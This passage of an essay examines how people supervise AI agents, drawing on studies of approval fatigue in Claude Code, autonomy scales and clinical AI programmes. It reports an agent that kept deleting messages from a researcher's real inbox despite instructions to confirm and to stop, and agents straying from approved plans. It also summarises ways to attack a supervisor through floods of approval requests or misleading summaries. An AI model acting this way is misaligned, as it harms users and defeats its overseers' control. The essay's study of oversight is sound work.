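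Anthropic sells the product and published these figures to justify showing fewer prompts, so it had a reason to want manual review to look bad. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and a developer guarding a company's customer database might well refuse more than 14%. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. The drop late in a session may partly reflect who got that far, because people who click without reading get through more prompts.

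Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice may be consistent with its results, because someone who sees one important prompt a week may read it much more carefully than someone on their sixtieth prompt of the afternoon.

People did much better in an independent experiment, though under easier conditions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 US adults who did not work in software as they supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in one day. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven.

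Participants in this group had only 18 prompts to read, all in plain language, and should have refused more than a third of the actions. Bad actions are much rarer in ordinary use, and people tend to miss more of them when they are rare. Some of the approvals were also hardly mistakes. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, the group blocked 68% of the actions they should have refused.

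Another group in Yan's experiment set rules before the day began. For spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, they chose whether the assistant could go ahead, had to ask first, or was forbidden to act. This group blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. They approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw.

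It isn't clear why they approved so many. They may have assumed that anything still reaching them had already been checked, much as some doctors override alerts because they expect the pharmacy to catch mistakes. Later recruits were all put in the group with standing rules, so the comparison isn't fully randomised. People in that group felt no less in control than the others, which suggests that feeling in control is poor evidence of being in control.

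### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) drew on usage data to compare new and experienced users of Claude Code. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, typically lasting about 45 seconds.

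Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but part of the rise in interruptions could come from the settings alone, because users who turn on automatic approval can no longer object by refusing a prompt and have to interrupt instead. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to keep using it.

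The recorded reasons for interrupting have little to do with danger. In 32% of cases, users wanted to supply missing technical information or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting. The data show that these users stay involved in the work, but not how many harmful actions anyone stops.

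Watching also gets harder as agents work for longer, because few people will watch an agent's commands for most of an hour. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

Reviewers of finished code also seem to become less careful with experience. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes AI agents had proposed to public software projects. The reviewers approved 30.1% of the changes in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8% in the later half. Their comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

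Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, and they treat the fall in comments as a sign of less careful inspection. Better code would also attract fewer comments, which weakens this evidence. They did not measure the code's quality directly, and all four agents they compared received updates during 2025, so the code may have improved.

### Overrides and approvals

A doctor who overrides an alert trusts their own judgement over the software's, while a developer who approves an AI agent's proposed command defers to the software. But in both cases the click is the quickest way back to work and is nearly always right, and people rarely get feedback that would teach them to slow down for the exceptions.

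Suppose a developer answers 100 prompts a day for 250 working days, and one command in 10,000 is dangerous. Reading each prompt for five seconds would take about 35 hours a year, and the developer would see two or three dangerous commands. Someone who catches 13.6% of them would stop about one every three years, so almost anyone would be tempted to skip reading the prompts.

Habitual approval is worse than habitual overriding in one respect. A doctor who dismisses an alert by reflex has at least chosen the order that goes ahead, but when a developer approves an agent's command by reflex, no person has considered it. Approval prompts can also be less selective than alerts. Even a bad drug alert appears because something about the order matched a rule, while a system that requires approval for every action will also prompt for harmless ones.

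An obvious response to both problems is to ask for approval less often, and about things that matter more. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes approval of individual actions as "already showing strain". It lists alternatives, including reviewing plans beforehand and flagging actions that can't be undone. It also describes the rules for Operator, an OpenAI agent that used a web browser. Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some risky tasks.

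Plans get more attention from users, but agents don't always follow them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. An approved plan could give a developer false confidence about a command that was never in it.

### A scale of autonomy for agents

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as how far its developers have designed it to work without its user. It sets out five levels, named after the user's role. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these levels and places them in a tradition that goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels. The table adds the nearest clinical cases.

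| Level | The user's role | How they share the work | Nearest clinical cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides; the agent helps on request, or suggests and waits | Drug alerts, AI Consult |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and act, and the user can take over at any time | An insulin pump whose user doses for meals; Sedasys, which lowered doses while a clinician raised them |
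| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences | No close match |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or before a consequential step | Automated ventilator weaning; Doctronic while physicians approve each renewal |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the user can watch or switch it off | Implantable defibrillator, autonomous eye screening, Doctronic's planned last phase |

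Feng and colleagues argue that developers choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, and the clinical cases support this. A defibrillator can do very little, but it acts on its own. The language model behind AI Consult could discuss almost any illness, but Penda only let it comment on a clinician's notes.

Some systems don't fit these levels well. MYCIN led the consultation and asked the doctor for facts, like an agent at level 3, but it never treated anyone, which puts it at level 1. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of robots in clinical care, warns that a single label can hide such differences. It recommends reporting separately what the machine can do, what the AI recommends, how far the work proceeds without a person, and who approves the work and is responsible for it.

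Claude Code is also hard to classify. When every approval prompt is on, the user is roughly an approver. With automatic approval, the user resembles an observer but can still interrupt and redirect the work, which Feng's observers can't.

The scale also assumes that the person who requests the work supervises it. This is usually true of a developer, who also bears the consequences if the program breaks. When Doctronic renews a prescription, the patient requests it and bears the risk, but a physician the patient never meets checks it. The term "the user" therefore doesn't fully describe either of them.

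### Whether agents meet the conditions for devices

The devices that treat patients without waiting for a clinician are allowed only a few actions. A coding agent with broad permissions can run nearly any command its user could. Even with just 20 possible actions at each step, a ten-step task has about ten trillion possible sequences. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers can't list every sequence in advance, so testing before release can't cover every failure.

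However, a developer can limit a general model to a short list of permitted actions. Utah's pilots allow software to renew listed drugs or choose among a few acne treatments, whatever else the underlying model could do. Whether an agent meets this condition therefore depends more on its permissions than on its intelligence. The rules Claude Code users write for themselves suggest that people under time pressure will often widen those permissions.

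Developers supervising coding agents get fast feedback, because they can run a program and see within seconds whether it crashes. This feedback is incomplete, since a program can pass its tests and still leak customers' data, but it is much better than the feedback on most clinical decisions. Some heart-failure drugs can raise a patient's potassium, and doctors usually check for this with a blood test a week or two after changing the dose. An agent that adjusted those drugs could make the same mistake for many patients before the first results arrived.

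Errors in code are also easier to undo, because programmers routinely keep earlier versions. In Anthropic's February study, Claude classified only 0.8% of almost a million agent actions as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a session with 500 actions would include about four irreversible ones. Claude could see only each action and its immediate context, so it may have lacked information such as whether a deleted file had a backup.

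Telling an agent to be careful doesn't make its actions reversible. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. A hard limit on what the agent could delete would have protected her better.

In medicine, an action that looks reversible may not be. A hospital can correct a false entry in a patient's record, but another doctor may already have prescribed treatment based on it. One participant in the interview study *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) warned that letting AI write patient histories into permanent records without oversight would, over enough patients, severely affect lives.

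Agents do worst on product stability. IDx locked its eye-screening software before its trial, but Stanford Medicine (2025) observes that a generative model can change daily and that a tool may have changed by the time its trial ends.

A company could freeze its model, but patients would then miss out on improvements. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that set the highest level at which an agent may operate. A certificate would lapse if the model, its tools or its surroundings changed, though minor updates could get a quicker review. This is sensible, but an agent that changes every few weeks would create a lot of work for its examiners.

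The remaining condition is that behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use. A glucose sensor sends a pump the same kind of number in a trial as at home. But an agent reads emails, web pages and files that anyone may have written, including people trying to trick it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work at Google DeepMind on possible attacks against the supervisor as well. An attacker could wear the supervisor down with approval requests, or make a harmful action look harmless in the summary the supervisor reads.

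Tests of single answers can also make a long task look safer than it is. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects itself, it will complete a 50-step task without error only about 60% of the time. Good agents fix many of their own mistakes, so their success rate could be much higher, but testing each step separately can't measure that. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* therefore calls for evaluating the whole path from decision to action.

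Coding is therefore close to the best case for agents. Much of the evidence also comes from coding, since software engineering accounts for nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's data. Anthropic cautions that checking an agent's output may take significant effort in fields such as medicine, which could make people slower to trust agents. A developer can often catch a bad program by running it, but a doctor checking a proposed change in treatment may have to read the patient's record and reason through the case again, which removes most of the time saved.

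### How much to let medical agents do

*Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) takes the cautious position that medical agents should act only under supervision. An agent could gather information and prepare work, but a clinician would have to approve anything with a high impact. For example, an agent monitoring a patient after surgery could retrieve laboratory results and follow trends by itself, but would have to consult a clinician before changing a dose or ordering a scan. Hospitals could widen these limits as the agent proved reliable in formal tests, and clinicians would remain responsible for the patient's care.

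This fits how hospitals already work, and it keeps someone answerable to the patient. Some people who build and use these systems want the same. One participant in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* said, "we don't like autonomy here." A nurse quoted in *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* would welcome a system that coordinated the next steps in a patient's care, but wanted to stay informed about what it did.

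*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) adds that language models do much better as aids than as independent decision-makers. This is a weaker argument than the one about responsibility because it relies on earlier reviews, and models have improved quickly since then.

The cautious position depends on clinicians considering each action before they approve it. If an agent asks a clinician to approve 60 high-impact actions in a shift, the clinician may soon approve them by reflex, and will still be responsible for the results. Dinc and Ardic partly anticipate this by proposing to monitor how often clinicians override the agent, but that rate wouldn't show whether clinicians read the requests they approved. Their article is a viewpoint with hypothetical examples, so it offers no evidence about how well clinicians would supervise such a system.

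*Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* proposes sorting tasks by risk so that fewer need approval. An agent could monitor laboratory values and spot missing tests automatically, while riskier actions would need a clinician's confirmation or go straight to a clinician. This is more practical than asking a clinician to approve every action. But someone still has to sort the tasks correctly, and a missing potassium test that is a minor omission for one kidney patient may be an emergency for another.

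Supporters of delegation would go further and let an agent treat patients once it has passed tests for a particular job. The most ambitious attempt is ADVOCATE, a four-year, $62.7 million programme from ARPA-H, a US agency that funds health research. Three teams are building agents to support people with heart failure between appointments and provide some care autonomously. They must apply for FDA authorisation within 24 months of receiving their contracts.

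The case for this begins with patients who have no doctor to supervise the agent. Nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist, according to ARPA-H. If a cardiologist has to approve every dose change, many patients will stay on too low a dose of a drug that could keep them out of hospital. A fair test would compare the agent with the care these patients get now, which may be an occasional visit to a distant clinic.

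ADVOCATE also tries to recreate some of the conditions that made devices safe. Its manager, the cardiologist Haider Warraich, said the programme chose heart failure partly because the FDA needs a defined intended use (BenefitsPRO, 2026). One of the teams, Updoc, will have a language model talk to patients, but rules written by clinicians will check every proposed action against approved protocols before it takes effect. Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, plans to run agents silently alongside normal care before testing them in randomised trials.

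These are still plans. According to Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*, the FDA had approved only predictive AI when the programme launched, so nobody had taken a generative system through this process. A team at Stanford University is building a second AI system to watch the agents for unsafe recommendations. The second system won't get tired as a human supervisor would, but if it was trained on similar data, it could share the agents' blind spots.

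Others doubt that the history of medical software is much of a guide to agents, partly because AI can do so much more. A model that can take a history and discuss the diagnosis is hardly the same kind of tool as a reminder program from 1976. The physician Robert Wachter, interviewed by KevinMD (2026), says that electronic records changed a lot but left being a doctor feeling much the same, whereas AI can reproduce much of what doctors thought only they could do.

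This objection is strong against findings that came from the software's limits. The amount of typing MYCIN required is no longer a problem, and an agent that could read the whole record might drop most of the false allergy alerts that annoy doctors. The objection is much weaker against findings about people, because better software changes how often a supervisor needs to step in but doesn't make the supervisor more attentive. Penda's clinicians ignored sound advice from a language model, and Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands from one of the most capable kinds of agent available.

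The other reason to doubt the comparison is that general agents have far fewer limits on what they can do than the devices that succeeded. A trial of an insulin pump doesn't show that it is safe to use software that might change a dose, email the patient and cancel an appointment in one afternoon. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that people lose the skills they need for supervision as they hand over more of the work. They want developers to build in pauses that give people time to think, and employers to rotate supervisors and have them practice their skills. Much of their evidence comes from older kinds of automation, so it is odd to use it to argue that lessons from earlier systems apply poorly to general agents. But the evidence does suggest that a human supervisor can't make up for missing limits on the agent.

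These two doubts lead to opposite policies. People impressed by what agents can do will think the old restrictions are out of date, while people worried about the range of possible actions will want tighter ones. ADVOCATE's design reflects part of each argument, using a capable model for the conversation and a fixed set of protocols for the treatment. Its trials will have to test whether patients do better when the agent changes a dose without waiting for a doctor.
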